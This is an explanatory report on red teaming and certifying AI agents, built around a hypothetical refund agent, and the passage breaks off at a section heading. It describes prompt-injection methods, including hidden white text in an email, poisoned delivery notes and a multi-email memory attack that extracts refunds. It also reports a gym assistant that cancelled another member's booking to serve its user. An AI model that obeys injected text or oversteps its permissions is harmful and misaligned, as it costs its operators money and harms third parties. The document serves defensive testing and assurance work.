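# Adversarial Testing and Independent Red Teaming of AI Agents Before Certification

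## What an AI agent certificate covers and where adversarial testing fits

An AI agent is an AI program that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions, usually through software tools. Companies now use agents for customer service, internal automation and writing production code, according to the American accounting firm Sensiba (2026), which was announcing that it had qualified to audit them. An agent that can send money or open customer files can also do harm, and a company that wants to buy or insure one often has little information beyond the developer's claims. Certification is meant to provide better evidence, in the form of a statement by a body other than the developer that a named version of a system met stated requirements. Part of the evidence for that statement comes from adversarial testing, in which people or programs deliberately attack the system to learn what a real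 attacker could make it do.

AIUC-1 is a certificate made for AI agents. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American firm that certifies, audits and insures agents. What such a certificate covers depends first on where the agent ends and the system around it begins.

### The agent and the system around it

In the summer of 2026 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, consulted on how banks and insurers should adopt AI. In its response, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the company AIUC proposed defining the agent and the agentic system separately. The agentic system is the whole deployment around one or more agents: models, prompts, tools, memory, permissions, other agents and human approvals. A system layer is any one part of the agentic system that an attacker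 could target.

A hypothetical retailer has a customer-service agent that reads incoming email, looks up customer records, writes replies and issues refunds of up to 500 dollars without approval. Larger refunds wait for an employee. The agent also keeps short notes on each case, which go back into its input when the same customer writes again. An outsider needs only the retailer's email address to try to manipulate the agent.

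| System layer | In the refund agent | What an outsider can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A language model from an outside supplier | Every email becomes part of its input |
| Prompt and policies | The retailer's instructions, including its refund rules | No way to edit them, though a careless reply may disclose them |
| Incoming material | Email text and attachments | Free to write anything |
| Customer records | Names, addresses, orders, payments | A customer can fill in some fields, such as a delivery note |
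| Tools | Record lookup, refund, reply | Only through the agent |
| Memory | Case notes | Through an email whose content ends up in a note |
| Permissions | Any customer record; refunds up to 500 dollars | No way to change them, but a successful attack has the full use of them |
| Human approval | An employee, for refunds above 500 dollars | Avoidable by asking for less |

The 500-dollar limit applies to each refund, so twenty successful emails can cost the retailer 10,000 dollars unless it also caps the number of refunds. AIUC wants financial institutions to track this kind of exposure: the speed and maximum value of the transactions an agent can start, and the time it takes to detect and reverse a wrong one.

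Suppose the supplier has tested the model carefully and found it hard to mislead. The result would be the same whether the retailer had set the limit at 500 dollars or 50,000, and whether the refund tool checked each request against a real order or paid any sum requested, because the test did not cover the limit or the tool. Conversely, a model that is easy to mislead may do little damage if the refund tool accepts only genuine orders and returns money only to the card that paid for them. AIUC concludes that an assessment of the model alone "cannot establish whether this configured deployment is appropriately controlled". The company sells assessments of configured deployments, an interest it discloses, but the argument does not depend on its authority. Tests of the model are still useful because they show how often it is misled, but they do not show whether the other controls would limit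 the damage.

For the same reason, an assessment has to name its operating envelope, meaning the uses, tools, permissions and limits that the assessors examined. If the retailer later lets the agent refund $5,000 or change delivery addresses, the old results no longer describe the system in use.

### Prompt injection

A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one sequence of text. A retailer's refund rules might come before a customer's email, but nothing in the model's design reliably prevents it from treating the email as instructions too. Prompt injection exploits this weakness with text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions.

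A direct injection comes from someone who addresses the agent as its user, for instance by telling it in a chat window that its earlier rules no longer apply. An indirect injection arrives in material the agent reads while working, such as an email, a web page or a file.

The refund agent has no public chat window, so an outsider has to attack it indirectly. He might write an ordinary complaint about a late parcel and add, in white text on a white background, a notice that head office has raised the compensation for late parcels to 500 dollars, payable at once. A human clerk would probably never see the notice, and one who did would be suspicious because it came from a stranger's account. The agent receives the text but not its colour. If the model treats the notice as an instruction, the refund tool pays with the retailer's full authority. The attacker could also put the notice in a delivery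 note weeks ahead, or word it so that it gets copied into the case notes and takes effect when he next writes. It is hard to tell from a particular system's design how often these attacks would succeed, which is why people test it.

### Tests, audits and certificates

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models or agents. Because they all get the same tasks, a benchmark does not cover this retailer's refund limit or its delivery notes.

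In an automated adversarial test, software generates, runs and scores the attack, and people review at most some of the results. Such a test might send the refund agent several thousand variants of the late-parcel email and count the refunds. The result is an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. This rate means little unless the testers also state how many attempts they allowed. Human red teaming is a planned attack by skilled people. They may use the same software, but they choose the targets and tactics, and one of them might be the first to think of the delivery note.

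An auditor works from evidence that already exists. For the refund agent, the auditor would ask for the refund tool's configuration, the log of its calls and the approval of the last change, and check each against the requirements. AIUC advises against relying on a model's own account of its reasoning, which may not match the steps the model took, and prefers records of inputs, tool calls, permissions and human approvals.

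Certification draws on audits and tests and ends in a public statement. AIUC distinguishes it from what it calls deployment-specific assurance. Certification ordinarily shows that something conforms to specified criteria, whereas deployment-specific assurance is a judgement on whether the controls around one particular use are well designed and work. In AIUC's view, neither guarantees safety.

Vendors and auditors use these terms more loosely. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that is also drafting its own scheme, describes AIUC-1 certification as "quarterly red-teaming" and an annual review of controls. Sensiba refers to thousands of adversarial prompts. A test that large almost certainly relies mostly on software, so a buyer who sees the term "red-teaming" used about a certificate should ask whether skilled people planned any of the attacks.

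### AIUC-1

AIUC developed the standard with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, and launched it in 2025. The release of 15 July 2026 has 51 active requirements: eight on data and privacy, ten on security, twelve on safety, four on reliability, fifteen on accountability and two on misuse that could harm society. AIUC merged two older requirements into others, and only their numbers remain.

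A requirement is usually a single general sentence. AIUC lists controls under it, divided into those a company should implement and those it may implement. Requirement D003, for example, covers safeguards against unsafe tool calls. AIUC's example is an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund, which is very close to the retailer's case. The company would show how it authorises and validates tools, what rate or transaction limits it has set, and what records it keeps of tool calls. Human approval for sensitive actions is a supplemental control and counts only if the company has selected it.

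A certified system may not have met all 51 requirements, because scoping determines which ones apply and some are optional. The optional ones include an alerting system that flags high-risk outputs for human review and mechanisms for intervening in real time. The refund agent could in principle earn a certificate even if no employee ever looks at a refund below 500 dollars, as long as its other safeguards satisfied the assessors. A retailer that wants to know whether people monitor the agent has to check the controls on which the certificate is based.

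Six of the requirements call for tests by outsiders. They concern:

- resistance to adversarial inputs, including prompt injection (B001);
- harmful outputs (C010);
- outputs outside the system's intended scope (C011);
- further risks that the customer defines (C012);
- hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model produces as if they were fact (D002);
- tool calls (D004).

For five of them, the requirement itself sets the interval at three months or less. For B001, the controls set the quarterly interval and give examples of what the testing might include, such as structured red teaming, prompt injection, attempts to talk the model out of its restrictions, and simulated malicious use of tools. The controls also suggest starting from a list of attack types in the 2023 edition of a taxonomy by NIST, the American standards agency, although AIUC cites the 2025 edition elsewhere in the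 same submission. Requirement C002 separately requires the company to run its own tests before deployment.

For the refund agent, B001 and D004 matter most. Under B001, testers would try to get a hostile email past the model, and under D004 they would try to trigger refunds, record lookups and decisions that the retailer never authorised. None of the 51 requirements sets a maximum attack success rate. AIUC expects each system's report to record the acceptance criteria along with the findings, so two certified agents may have met different criteria.

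Three parties share the work of certification. The developer supplies the system and the evidence. An external auditor reviews the controls, and Sensiba says this review extends to production code, configuration and logs. AIUC runs the technical tests, reviews the audit material and issues the certificate. Schellman (2026), an American audit firm, announced in February that it had become the first authorised auditor, and described the same division of labour. BSI, a large international certification body, also offers the audit of operational controls (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). AIUC accredits the auditors too, and before it gave Sensiba full accreditation, it observed the firm's "witness audit" of Cresta, a customer-service platform.

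Schellman describes the certification steps in an article for the Cloud Security Alliance. The parties first define which agentic systems to assess. A company with several agents typically starts with the riskiest, judged by autonomy, access to sensitive data and the consequences of failure. AIUC then gathers policies, technical documents and test procedures, identifies gaps and works with the company to close them. The technical tests and the full audit follow. Most organisations need about four to eight weeks. AIUC therefore helps fix a system that it later tests and certifies, which bears on how independent the result is.

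The certificate is valid for 12 months, with tests repeated at least every three months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from the vendor of a certified customer-service agent. The usual customer-service risks it lists closely match the refund agent's weak points: data leakage, hallucinations, prompt injection, unsafe tool calls, harmful outputs and poor escalation to humans. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* also recommends the certificate for agents that deal with customers or have access to confidential data, and the refund agent does both.

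It is harder to tell what a certificate covers when its holder sells a platform. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) reports that the voice-AI company ElevenLabs went through more than 5,000 adversarial simulations to obtain AIUC-1 certification, and that insurers then offered a policy covering what its customers' agents do. That number measures effort, and a buyer would also need to know how many of the simulated attacks succeeded. According to the same announcement, the platform runs over three million voice agents for businesses, so 5,000 simulations cannot have covered every combination of prompts, tools and permissions among them. AIUC itself advises banks that provider-level certificates inform a buyer's checks but do not show that a specific use is properly configured, and the same applies to other buyers. If the retailer had bought its refund agent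 from a certified vendor, it would still have to test the agent with its own refund limit and customer records.

In October 2026 the AICPA, the professional body of American certified public accountants, joined with AIUC to offer an assurance certification, as Bramwell (2026) reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. The two call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, a claim they still need to support. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) says the offering combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, the AICPA's established framework for reports on how a service company protects its systems and its customers' data. Many corporate buyers already ask their suppliers for a SOC 2 report, so the partnership may bring agent certification to companies that would not have looked for it. SOC 2 covers a company's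 controls in general, so the evidence on how an agent behaves under attack has to come from AIUC-1.

### ISO/IEC 42001 certifies something else

Buyers will often encounter ISO/IEC 42001 certification before they encounter an AI agent certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures by which an organisation runs its AI work. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit. An accredited certification body first reviews the management system's documents and design, then examines whether the system works in practice. The certificate lasts three years.

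An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can name an AI agent without certifying the agent itself. Sensiba's *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope* gives a sample scope statement for an invented company that sells a "Debra AI Agent solution". In that sample, the auditor certifies the management system that governs the company's role as a provider. The statement mentions Debra only as the product through which the company delivers its service.

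The retailer could hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate while its refund agent was paying strangers. The auditors would check that the retailer assesses the risks of its AI systems, assigns someone to manage them and reviews the outcome. An organisation that does this well is more likely to have considered hostile email and to act when someone reports a problem, so the certificate is some evidence about the agent's security. But the retailer could pass the audit without anyone having tested the agent with a hostile email.

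The two schemes also differ in who accredits the auditors. Three national bodies accredit BSI for ISO/IEC 42001 (ANAB in the US, RvA in the Netherlands and UKAS in the UK), while AIUC itself accredits auditors for AIUC-1. Schellman and Sensiba, which both sell audits for each scheme, present the two as complements. They have a commercial interest in saying so, but they are probably right, because a company can have good management without resistance to attack, or the reverse.

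### From test to release

For the refund agent, the retailer and the certifier would first specify the version to be tested and its operating envelope. Testers then attack that version and document each finding, which is a case in which the agent did something its requirements forbid, such as paying a refund because of a hidden line in an email. They repeat the attack to see how often it works, and they grade the finding's severity, meaning how bad the consequences are given who could exploit the weakness and what that person could reach. The retailer makes repairs, the testers try again, and the certifier decides whether to certify this version. The retailer decides whether to release the agent and records its deployment status as approved, conditionally approved, restricted, suspended or retired.

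## How automated adversarial tests work and what they miss

An automated test can attack the refund agent overnight and again after every change, which would take people weeks. The result depends on which threats the testers list, how the software writes the attacks, what it records and what it counts as a success.

### From threat list to report

Automated adversarial testing starts with a list of threats. *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2026) groups them into seven domains: governance, output quality, tool misuse, privacy, reliability, agent behaviour and access control. Governance here covers agents that pursue a stand-in for their real goal, such as a booking agent that clears its queue by cancelling reservations. The paper's authors work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security tools.

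*Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from Tencent, divides the system into layers instead, because each layer needs its own method. More than 1,400 fixed rules identify server software with known vulnerabilities. A language model reads the code and descriptions of tools, where a flaw may have no recognisable signature. Another model attacks the running agent through conversation. To test the underlying model, the framework applies a library of jailbreaks (ways of talking a model out of its restrictions) to about 7,200 harmful requests. Testers using this approach on the refund agent would examine the refund tool's code as well as the emails.

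The next step turns each threat into attacks. Kumar and colleagues give their generator seed requests for each domain, and it varies, combines and complicates them to produce 120 scenarios, most of them multi-turn conversations. They discard scenarios that look unrealistic and replace those that provoke no worrying response from a baseline agent with strong safety instructions. This saves time on weak attacks, but leaving them out means that the results do not estimate how often an ordinary attack would work.

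The software then runs the attacks. In the Tencent framework, a model first converses with the agent to find out what it can do. Four workers then probe in parallel for data leakage, tool abuse, indirect injection and access beyond the user's authority. Each worker starts with a direct request and tries disguised ones only if the agent refuses. If the agent seems to lack the relevant capability, the worker sends at most one light probe, and it stops looking for a type of finding once it has confirmed one instance. These rules are sensible because every exchange with a hosted agent costs money, and the report lists the total number of exchanges. But one success shows only that an attack can work, so testers who want to know how often it works have to keep trying.

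While the attacks run, the software has to record what the agent does as well as what it writes. The refund agent might tell a customer that it has refused a refund after the tool has already paid it, or promise a refund that it never issues. The log must therefore include the inputs and result of every tool call, and the testers should compare the payment records and case notes before and after each attack. Kumar and colleagues worked only through the public interfaces of the systems they tested. A buyer can test an agent this way without its source code, but the evidence will lack anything the interface does not show.

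Scoring is most reliable when a rule can do it. For the refund agent, a rule could flag every refund without a matching order. Yang and colleagues use markers, where the tester puts a unique token on a page and records a finding only if the agent fetches the page and the token appears in its reply. They accept only evidence from the agent's response, because the testers wrote the hostile input themselves. A marker doesn't establish whether the agent would follow a more harmful instruction. An agent that adds a harmless word to its reply because a stranger's document told it to might still refuse to send the stranger money. Markers also can't show whether a reply gave a customer something he had no right to see, because that depends on context. Yang and colleagues rate their evidence on access violations as the weakest of the four families. Testers often have a language model judge such cases.

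In the Enkrypt framework, people review only the scenarios that an AI judge scores above 0.6. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, answers five to seven yes-or-no questions about each scenario, such as whether the agent disclosed personal data without authorisation, and the score is the share of criteria that the agent violated. With five criteria, the agent has to violate four before anyone reviews the scenario. If the refund agent pays one stranger 500 dollars and does nothing else wrong, it scores 0.2 and nobody checks. In a comparison on 200 responses per system, the judge agreed strongly with manual assessment at high scores and less on borderline cases, so people are reviewing the cases where the judge is most reliable. The retailer would do better to send every unauthorised payment to a person, whatever the total score.

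The last step is a report. In the Tencent framework, the report lists each finding with a title, a risk type, a severity, a suggested fix and the conversation that established it.

Kumar and colleagues ran their pipeline on a restaurant receptionist with five tools and on a stock adviser made up of three cooperating agents, testing each system with four models. Scores out of 100 are the average share of violated criteria, with a little extra weight for findings that people confirmed. The receptionist averaged 29.5 and the stock adviser 40.5. Governance averaged 56.25 for both. The stock adviser scored 65 on privacy, which does not mean that 65% of the attacks succeeded. Kumar and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more than the choice of model, but two systems are too few to show that, especially when they also differ in purpose, tools and software framework. The choice of model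 also clearly mattered in places. For example, the stock adviser's agent-behaviour score averaged 46 but reached 85 with one model. Another model crashed during the stock adviser's access-control test, and they recorded a zero, the score of a perfectly safe agent. Excluding that zero would raise the average access-control score from 11.25 to 15.

### Fixed test sets and adaptive attackers

A fixed test set contains the same attacks every time, so when the supplier updates the refund agent's model, the retailer can resend the same thousand emails and see whether an old weakness has come back. Software engineers call this regression testing, and it works because only the agent has changed between runs.

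AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, became a widely used test set for agents. It simulates office work, the messaging service Slack, travel booking and banking. Each test case pairs an ordinary task with an attacker's goal. In one banking case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and an attacker who controls the bill's text wants as much money as possible sent to his own account. The attack counts as successful only if the agent completes the attacker's goal. A separate measure is the number of ordinary tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking it. The refund agent could be tested this way with few changes.

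Early AgentDojo tests mostly used handwritten attack templates. Later work has mostly kept the benchmark's simulated settings and scoring while adding stronger attackers. An adaptive attacker changes its tactics in response to the target. It is often a second language model that reads each refusal and tries another approach, or one trained on earlier attempts.

In *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, Zhu and Yang (2026) trained such an attacker, TrajRed, on AgentDojo cases. For each training case and template, a model wrote ten versions of the attack, and they ran each one against the agent. They then compared the agent's tool calls with a reference path, the ordered calls that the attacker's goal requires. If the agent makes the first three of four calls, the score is 0.75, even if the attack ultimately fails. Training favoured the versions that got further along the path and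 gave more weight to larger differences in score.

The researchers then attacked an agent built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in 141 cases held back from training. The plainest handwritten template never succeeded, so a tester who tried only that template would have called the agent safe. The best handwritten template had an average success rate of 21.3%, compared with 34.9% for an earlier trained attacker called AdvAgent and 41.8% for TrajRed. Another trained attacker, RL-Hammer, averaged only 16.6%, so training alone does not guarantee a stronger attack. These averages weight the four settings equally, although Slack has 16 of the held-out cases and office work has 82. TrajRed succeeded in 77.1% of its Slack runs and 16.9% of its office runs, and its average falls to about 29% if every case counts equally.

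Scoring the whole sequence of actions shows testers where a failed attack stopped, which a pass or fail result does not. But the score is easy to misread. In one Slack case, the attacker wanted the messages from every channel posted to an outside website. A handwritten template scored 0.83 because the agent listed and read the channels, even though it never posted anything. The user had asked the agent to find the channel with the fewest messages, so it would probably have made most of those calls without an attack. The refund agent has the same problem, because both an attack and its normal work start with looking up a customer record. Testers should therefore score some runs without an attack and count only the progress beyond that baseline. The score helped modestly as a training signal. An attacker that Zhu and Yang trained on final success alone reached 37.0%, and the progress score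 improved on this only when larger differences carried more weight.

Fixed and adaptive tests work best together. An adaptive attacker is better at finding new weaknesses. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) cites a similar result for generated tests, which exposed substantially more unsafe behaviour than fixed suites. But an adaptive attacker sends different attacks each time, so a lower success rate next month may only reflect chance. The retailer can solve this by adding each successful attack to its fixed set.

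### What PyRIT can test

Many teams start from an existing tool. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) name three widely used ones: Garak, a vulnerability scanner from Nvidia; Promptfoo, which runs tests from configuration files; and PyRIT, an open-source toolkit from Microsoft. They argue that all three tools leave the operator a lot of work setting up attacks and interpreting results. Their company, Dreadnode, offers an agent that does this work.

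Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), a joint project with the OWASP AI Exchange, compared PyRIT's capabilities with what testing an agent requires. PyRIT did well on text-based tasks. It sends prompts in bulk, conducts adaptive multi-turn conversations, disguises requests through encoding or translation, scores the replies and logs everything. The evaluators put its coverage of these core tasks above 95%. They also considered it easy to build into a development process, so that tests run whenever someone changes the system.

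The evaluators put PyRIT's coverage of the system around the model at 40%. PyRIT has access to the model's replies but not to records of which tools the agent actually called. It does not track the agent's internal state and has no built-in way to test several agents working together. It can try to plant a false memory over several turns, but it can assess the result only from what the model writes afterwards. If the retailer only ran PyRIT against the refund agent, it would learn whether the agent says it has paid, but it would have to connect PyRIT to the refund tool's logs to check whether money moved. The evaluators treat this as extra engineering. They also expect an expert to choose the strategy, find an attacker model that does not refuse to write attacks, and interpret the output.

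### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on the set of attacks testers draw from, the conditions under which they attack, the criterion for success and how they combine repeated attempts. Two rates can be compared if they estimate comparable quantities and each test measures its quantity accurately. The researchers argue that red-teaming studies often compare rates for quantities that aren't comparable. They liken this to ranking two medical treatments by comparing two-year survival under one with three-year survival under the other.

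The number of attempts alone can greatly change the test result for the same agent. Suppose each hostile email has a 2% chance of making the refund agent pay, independently of the others. An attacker who sends 50 emails then succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

A reader can't reliably calculate the success rate over repeated attempts from the rate for a single attempt. Suppose an attacker's emails succeed 50% of the time on a single attempt. If half of the emails always work and the other half never do, the rate stays at 50% however often the attacker repeats them. If every email works half the time, ten attempts per email raise the rate to 99.9%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this with 100 harmful prompts. When they raised the model's temperature, a setting that makes its output more random, the average rate for a single attempt stayed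 mostly flat, but the chances of success for individual prompts spread out much more.

The success rate depends on the model writing the attacks as well as on the attempts themselves. In Zhu and Yang's tests of an agent built on Gemma-3-12B, the TrajRed method succeeded 29.3% of the time with one model writing the attacks and 23.8% with another. The attacks must also suit the target. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of a banking chatbot, for which a success rate means little if the attacks have nothing to do with banking. They add that a rate describes only the session that produced it and may not recur, so testers should run the test several times.

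Three results from 2026 show how little a bare percentage conveys:

| Work | Target | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Stock adviser made up of three agents | Average share of criteria violated | 40.5 out of 100 |
| Zhu and Yang | One agent in simulated workplaces | Attacker's goals completed, with one planted text per run | 41.8% |
| Dheekonda and colleagues | Llama Scout, a model tested without an agent around it | Attacks judged successful, with a search through many prompts | About 85% |

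The first two figures are almost equal but measure different things. The third is twice as high, but Llama Scout had no refund tool or customer records to misuse, so the figure does not show that it is more dangerous than either agent.

### When a model is the judge

The attack success rate depends on who decides what counts as a success, even when the attacks and the target are the same. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or let the judge decide what was harmful.

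The authors then gave identical outputs from two older chat models to eight automated judges. One of them had also labelled 1,040 of the responses by hand and counted 48 successful attacks. All eight judges gave the same verdict on 928 responses, which sounds reassuring. But 39 of the 48 successes were among the 112 on which they disagreed. The judges also erred in different ways:

- A simple search for refusal phrases missed 7 successes and added 27 false alarms.
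- Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, missed 3 and added 20.
- The classifier from the benchmark HarmBench missed 21 and added 6.
- OpenAI's moderation tool missed 35 and added 45, so more than three quarters of what it flagged was wrong.

Two of the judges disagreed on which model was easier to attack. With the HarmBench classifier, the attack success rate was 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, though the gap was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With OpenAI's tool, it was 3.5% for Llama-2 and 7.7% for Llama-3. The hand labels showed little difference between the models. HarmBench had missed many successful requests for misinformation, and OpenAI's tool had flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. The success rate also depends on the cutoff. One judge scored responses from 1 to 5, and its attack success rate was 4.6% if a score of 3 counted as a success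 and 1.3% if only a 5 did.

The hand labels come from a single annotator and the study did not involve agents, so its error rates are weak evidence about the refund agent. They do show why testers should state their criterion and cutoff, and check the judge against a human-labelled sample. Testers should also report the version of the judge model. When Yang and colleagues gave nine models the same instructions for finding malicious skills (add-on packages for agents), the models wrongly flagged between 1.2% and 18.7% of harmless skills.

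False alarms distort results more when attackers get many attempts. Suppose the judge flags 2% of harmless replies and the agent never does anything wrong. If the software makes up to 100 attempts and stops at the first flagged reply, it will report a success 87% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) corrects for this by multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. In one of the paper's comparisons, the attack with the highest reported rate, which samples many variants of a request, had the lowest rate after the correction. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses for each behaviour instead of stopping at the first. For the refund agent, a payment log would settle most cases, and the judge would be needed only where the harm lies in the wording of a reply.

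Text that manipulates the refund agent may also manipulate the model that judges the transcript. Yang and colleagues instruct their auditing model to treat everything it examines as untrusted data, and build the software so that text from the target cannot add tasks or end the scan.

### What a low rate can hide

An automated test covers only the threats on its list. A vendor given only a short description of the refund agent might list the emails and leave out the delivery notes. Questioning the agent might not reveal the notes either, since it may not mention where its records come from. The test would then report a low attack success rate that is correct for email but doesn't cover the notes. Experiments that compare human testers with automation can measure how much people add by finding such gaps.

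Automated tests are also weak at finding long attacks that span several layers. In Zhu and Yang's tests, the attacker plants one text and cannot intervene afterwards, and the Enkrypt scenarios end after at most five turns. An attack through the refund agent's case notes needs two emails, perhaps weeks apart. Test software that resets the agent after every email cannot reproduce this attack.

A low attack success rate may also mean that the agent is too weak to carry out the attack. Zhu and Yang tested a very small model that completed only 10.2% of its ordinary tasks, and attacks on it succeeded 0.1% of the time. If the retailer replaced such a model with a more capable one, as most buyers would, attacks could succeed more often. The rate does not always rise with capability, since the largest model they tested was attacked successfully less often than the middle-sized ones. Still, test results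 should always show the attack success rate next to the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes.

Finally, a developer can fit a defence to the test. Zhu and Yang also built a guard that watches the agent's tool calls and blocks those that resemble earlier attacks. It cut TrajRed's success from 41.8% to zero, while the agent still completed 52.7% of its ordinary tasks, against 54.0% without the guard (though elsewhere the paper gives 30.8% for the same unguarded agent). The guard also stopped nearly all the other attacks they tried. But the earlier attacks it uses for comparison came from TrajRed's own runs on the training cases. They divided the cases by pairs of task and attacker's goal, so a held-out case will usually combine a task and a goal that both occurred in training, but not together. They also left the attack methods unchanged when they switched the guard on. These results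 therefore show that the guard stops familiar kinds of attack. A proper test would need an attacker that can observe what the guard blocks and adapt.

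## How human red teams test an agent and what they add

Most gaps in an automated test come from decisions made before the test starts, such as which threats to list and when to reset the agent. A human red team can change those decisions during an attack. If the refund agent quotes a delivery note in a reply, a tester can abandon the email she was writing and put her next instruction in a delivery note.

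Suppose the retailer hires three testers to attack the refund agent for two weeks. Security firms call this an engagement, and its value depends heavily on what the retailer and the testers agree on before testing begins.

### Planning the engagement

The testers and the retailer first need to agree on a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want and what they can reach. The obvious attacker is a stranger who wants money, but a customer with an account can also write delivery notes and may want another customer's address. If the retailer considers only the stranger, the testers will have no reason to open customer accounts.

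The testers then turn the threat model into a list of tests. The Cloud Security Alliance published a guide for this step in August 2025, leaving threat modelling itself to a separate framework called MAESTRO. According to a summary, *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, the guide has 12 categories, each with steps that a tester can carry out. Applied to the refund agent, they might look like this:

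| Category in the guide | What the team could try |
|---|---|
| Authorisation and control hijacking | Get the agent to look up records that the sender has no right to see |
| Checker out of the loop | Ask for 900 dollars when the employee who approves large refunds is away |
| Critical system interaction | Very little, because the agent controls no machinery |
| Goal and instruction manipulation | Send refund rules that conflict with the retailer's |
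| Hallucination exploitation | Mention a promise nobody made and see whether later steps treat it as fact |
| Impact chain and blast radius | Use the agent's credentials to get into the retailer's other systems |
| Knowledge base poisoning | Put false information in the records the agent consults |
| Memory and context manipulation | Plant a false case note, or look for one customer's data in another's case |
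| Orchestration and multi-agent exploitation | Nothing, unless the retailer adds a second agent, for instance to sort the email |
| Resource and service exhaustion | Flood the inbox until record lookups fail |
| Supply chain and dependency attacks | Check whether an altered tool could reach the live agent unnoticed |
| Untraceability | Cause a refund that the logs do not connect to any email |

Three people cannot cover all of this equally well in two weeks. They will probably concentrate on refunds and customer data, and they should record what they left out.

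The rules of engagement state what the testers may do. ZwillGen's *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026) lists what the law firm settles before it tests a client's agent: the test accounts, the environments, the limits on data, the prohibited actions, the conditions for stopping and the procedure for urgent findings. For the refund agent, the testers might agree to send refunds only to their own test cards and to stop immediately if a real customer's record appears. They also need a phone number that someone answers at night, so that they can report urgent findings.

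The retailer also has to decide how much to tell the team. Testers who get only the email address start where a stranger would, but they may spend most of the two weeks learning what a patient attacker could find out over several months. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving human testers the details of every defence. A sensible compromise is to let the team work from outside for the first two days and then give them the prompts, the tool definitions and the logs. If the testers can get a refund before then, the retailer learns that an attacker would not need inside knowledge.

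### From reconnaissance to a chain of weaknesses

The testers first map the agent's tools, permissions, memory and connections to other systems. ZwillGen reports that testers often find at this step that the system can do more than its product team intended. A feature that lets an agent read files or run one limited command may look safe alone but be dangerous when combined with another tool. The refund agent's lookup tool might accept any customer's email address, although the agent only needs the record of the person who wrote to it.

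Suppose a tester orders an umbrella and asks where it is. The reply repeats her delivery note, so she knows the agent reads them. A few days later she asks what she said last time, and the answer shows her roughly how the agent words its case notes. She then writes that a colleague has cleared her account for goodwill refunds. The agent pays nothing, but it records that the customer "reports clearance for goodwill refunds". After two more friendly emails, the agent has rewritten the note without the word "reports". She asks for 480 dollars, gets it, and asks for the same amount again the next day.

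No single step looks like a serious failure. The agent answered a question, kept a note and paid two refunds below its limit. Software that scores each email separately would flag little before the first payment, and a check on refund size would pass that payment too. The weaknesses are in different layers of the system: incoming material, memory, the refund tool and the limit for human approval. ZwillGen describes approval as a common weak point, because an agent can split a consequential action into steps that each seem routine.

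ZwillGen's testers also give an agent an ordinary objective, block the expected way to achieve it and see how the agent responds. The agent may ask for help or stop, or it may treat the block as a technical problem. The firm cites an Australian gym member who asked an AI assistant to book a class. The assistant found a way to book beyond the permitted period and cancelled another member's waiting-list place to move its user up. To test the refund agent this way, testers could switch off the refund tool during a legitimate complaint and see whether the agent tries to compensate the customer some other way. ZwillGen, which sells this kind of test, says it has seen such improvisation repeatedly but gives no counts.

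### Evidence and debrief

Testers have to collect evidence while they work, because they may not be able to reconstruct a chain like the umbrella case afterwards. ZwillGen keeps the prompts, the agent's plans, tool calls, timestamps, logs, configuration changes and screenshots, and records each change in strategy. Testers should also record failed attempts, because otherwise the retailer cannot tell an attack that the agent resisted from one that nobody tried.

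ZwillGen's reports state what a realistic attacker could achieve, what part the agent played in building the attack, whom it could affect, and which controls failed to prevent or detect it. They also separate ordinary software vulnerabilities from unsafe model behaviour, faults in how the parts work together, and product decisions with security consequences. This distinction affects which repair will work. The retailer could retrain the model for months without fixing the umbrella attack, whereas a daily cap on refunds per customer would limit the loss immediately.

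At the debrief, the testers take the retailer's engineers through each chain, and the engineers compare it with what they saw at the time. The *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)* suggests measuring how long the defenders took to detect and contain an attack, and how many malicious actions they missed. If nobody at the retailer noticed the second 480-dollar payment, that is a separate problem from the agent making it.

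### Why two experiments from 2025 seem to disagree

A retailer could buy a lot of automated testing for the cost of three human testers, so it matters whether people find more problems. Two experiments from 2025 appear to have produced opposite results.

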